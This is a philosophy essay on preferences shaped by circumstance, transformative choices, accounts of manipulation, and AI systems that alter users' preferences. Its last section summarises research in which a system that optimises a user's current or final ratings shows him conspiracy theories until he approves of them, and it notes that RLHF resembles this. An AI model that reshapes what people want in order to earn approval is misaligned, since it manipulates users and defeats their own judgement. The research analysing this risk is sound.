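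A mother who eats last and says that this is how it should be may have worked out that if she complained, she would lose the support of her husband's family, on whom her children depend. If so, her standards haven't changed, and she is making a reasonable choice among bad options. An outsider who thinks she has absorbed a low opinion of herself, and calls her preference defective, would then be wrong about the facts as well as insulting her. This mistake could also do practical harm, because officials who think her judgement is damaged may stop asking her what would help.

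### Two tests that can disagree

These criticisms suggest testing a preference by asking whether the person would endorse the way it was formed, or whether it is compatible with basic flourishing, such as being adequately fed, healthy and safe.

The two tests give different results for a girl whose family feeds her brothers first. At fifteen she decides that craving food she will never get is making her miserable, so she trains herself to be content with less. She remembers the decision clearly and would make it again. Her preference passes the first test, but she is anaemic and often faint, so it fails the second.

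They disagree in the opposite direction about a boy whose parents want him to be a doctor. Whenever he plays the violin, his parents secretly make something unpleasant happen afterwards, until he can't bear the instrument. He becomes a healthy, contented doctor, and is furious when an aunt tells him what they did. His preference for medicine over music is compatible with flourishing, but he doesn't endorse how he came to have it.

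Someone who relies on the first test can say that the problem in the girl's case is her situation, not her preference. That seems true, but it also means the test can't detect the problem. David Zimmerman, whose objection Colburn discusses, worried that Elster's view can't distinguish healthy character planning from *self-abnegation*, in which someone deliberately extinguishes her desires because she has so few options.

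The second test easily identifies the girl's problem, since hardly anyone thinks anaemia is good for her. It is much less useful for the knee patient. People can flourish without climbing hills, so the test can't show whether she lost anything when she stopped wanting to climb them. It also relies on somebody else's view of what flourishing requires, and that view becomes more contestable as the list of requirements gets longer.

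The girl's case is also a problem for the default definition of actual goodness. If she would still approve of eating less after learning everything about nutrition, then eating less is good for her by that definition. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a standard besides her informed approval. A sensible first step is to make more food available and see whether she still wants so little. That would give her a real choice without assuming that her judgement is defective, although a habit formed under scarcity may persist after the scarcity ends.

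### Choices that change the chooser

People also change their own standards through their choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if having it is the only way to learn what it is like and it also changes the person deeply, for example by altering her core preferences. Paul (2019) uses the example of an invitation to become a vampire. However much a human learns beforehand, she can't know what being a vampire will be like. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

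The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling may already know a good deal about being a parent. We can also sometimes choose well without knowing what an experience is like. For example, if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it but can't describe what they saw, it is rational to look. Paul answers that many people want to decide whether to have children based on what it would be like for them, and a person who relies on such reports isn't choosing on that basis.

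Another weakness of the reports is that an experience can change the standards people use to judge it. If every vampire recommends becoming one, life as a vampire may be wonderful, or the bite may only make people approve of being vampires.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. The table shows how she rates each life out of 100 now, and how she would rate it once she was living it.

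| | Her rating now | Her rating later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 40 | 80 |
| Staying childless | 60 | 70 |

A woman might prefer to stay childless now, but later be glad of her choice whether or not she has children. Her later approval then can't show that she chose correctly, because she would also have approved of the alternative.

Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the ratings of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If *w* is the weight of the woman's present self and the rest goes to her later self, then

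value of having a child = 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*)

value of staying childless = 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*).

With equal weights, staying childless wins by 65 to 60. Having a child wins only if her present self gets less than a third of the weight. She might argue for a weight that low because she will spend many more years as her later self. But the choice she is trying to make is what would give her later self those preferences.

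Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people whose interests she has to balance against her own. The method also assumes that the ratings are on the same scale, although the parent's 80 and the childless woman's 60 may not be strictly comparable. Pettigrew suggests a way to match the scales, but whether any such method works is still disputed. Rosati raised a similar problem about comparing a religious life with a secular one.

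Some people regard the person they might become as a stranger. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist. If he later says he sees the world more clearly, she has to decide whether he has learned something or the money has made him selfish.

Neither self's verdict automatically settles the question, because the later self knows what the new life is like but has different standards, and the earlier self is judging a life she has never lived. We can give the later verdict more weight when it rests on something she could have explained to her earlier self. A mother who says "I had expected to lose all my friends, and I didn't" is correcting a prediction about something she already cared about. If she says only that friends no longer matter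 to her, her earlier self has much less reason to be persuaded.

### Manipulation, persuasion and teaching

The violinist's parents manipulated him, but people also change each other's standards in ways that seem acceptable. The difference is hard to explain, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sets out several accounts of it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the violinist, who had no idea why he had come to hate his instrument. But a teenager who nags his mother for a new phone may also be manipulating her, even though she will almost certainly notice.

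In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. But suppose a friend tells the knee patient that he will stop visiting her if she has the operation. He means it, so she is right to believe him, and her distress suits the situation. This is emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulation, but he hasn't tricked her.

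The two accounts can also disagree about the same act. Suppose a surgeon knows that a patient would refuse an operation if he said that 10% of people die, so he tells her that 90% survive. If she doesn't realise that his wording affects her, the influence is hidden. On Noggle's account, the surgeon's aim matters. If he thinks the death rate would frighten her more than it should, he may be trying to make her emotions fit the facts better.

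In 2025, Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging acts against her own better judgement, which is a mistake even if all her beliefs are true. In a book published the same year, Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition of manipulation will succeed and that influences are manipulative to different degrees.

Rational persuasion is the easiest kind of influence to separate from manipulation, because the persuader offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Teaching is harder to separate. A small child doesn't notice that her bedtime stories are making cruelty seem ugly, so the stories may wrongly count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Noggle's account handles this case better, since the child's parents think cruelty really is ugly and want her feelings to reflect that.

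Some accounts make manipulation depend on what the influencer believes. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards Noggle's as the most significant of these. Noggle's account implies that a sincere fanatic who teaches his daughter to despise outsiders isn't manipulating her, even though she may grow up to approve of terrible things. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the attitudes being taught are in fact faulty. By that test the fanatic is manipulating her, but we can apply it only if we already know which attitudes are faulty. So a person can't tell whether to trust her own values just by establishing that nobody manipulated her. It would be more reassuring if the people who taught her those values had also taught her how to criticise them.

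### When an AI system can change what people want

Accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's intentions are hard to apply to software, which may not have any. Carroll, Foote and colleagues avoid this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

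In one example, an AI system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first he rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them once makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he now rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views.

Suppose the system acts three times and shows Bob conspiracy theories each time. His initial preferences give a total of −300. His current preferences, those he has when each action begins, give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. His final preferences give 300, because by the end he approves even of the first action.

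| Preferences used | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

A system that follows Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone, while one that follows his current or final preferences will convert him. If there are only two steps, though, his current preferences favour leaving him alone, by 20 to 0, because his later enthusiasm doesn't have time to outweigh his first objection.

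Real training methods can resemble each of these choices. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a recommendation system to collect clicks over time is like using current preferences, and standard RLHF is like using final preferences, since an answer can influence people before they rate it. Developers who model what someone wants and then train a system to satisfy that model may be using initial preferences.

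Following Bob's initial preferences gives the attractive answer here, but only because he starts out with sensible views. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed them would keep him one. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both. The rule would have to include other information, such as whether the change depends on false claims or how it affects the person's health.

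The researchers also consider a more cautious rule, which lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on her sofa. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

Bob and Diana are invented, and there is much less evidence about how long real people's attitudes stay changed. In British experiments on political persuasion (Hackenburg et al., 2025), roughly two-fifths of the immediate effect of a conversation with an AI system remained when researchers contacted some participants again a month later. But someone who still supports a policy after a month may remember a fact she learned and judge the policy by the same standards as before. Researchers could check whether her standards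 had changed by asking conditional questions, as they could have done with the voters in Dallas.
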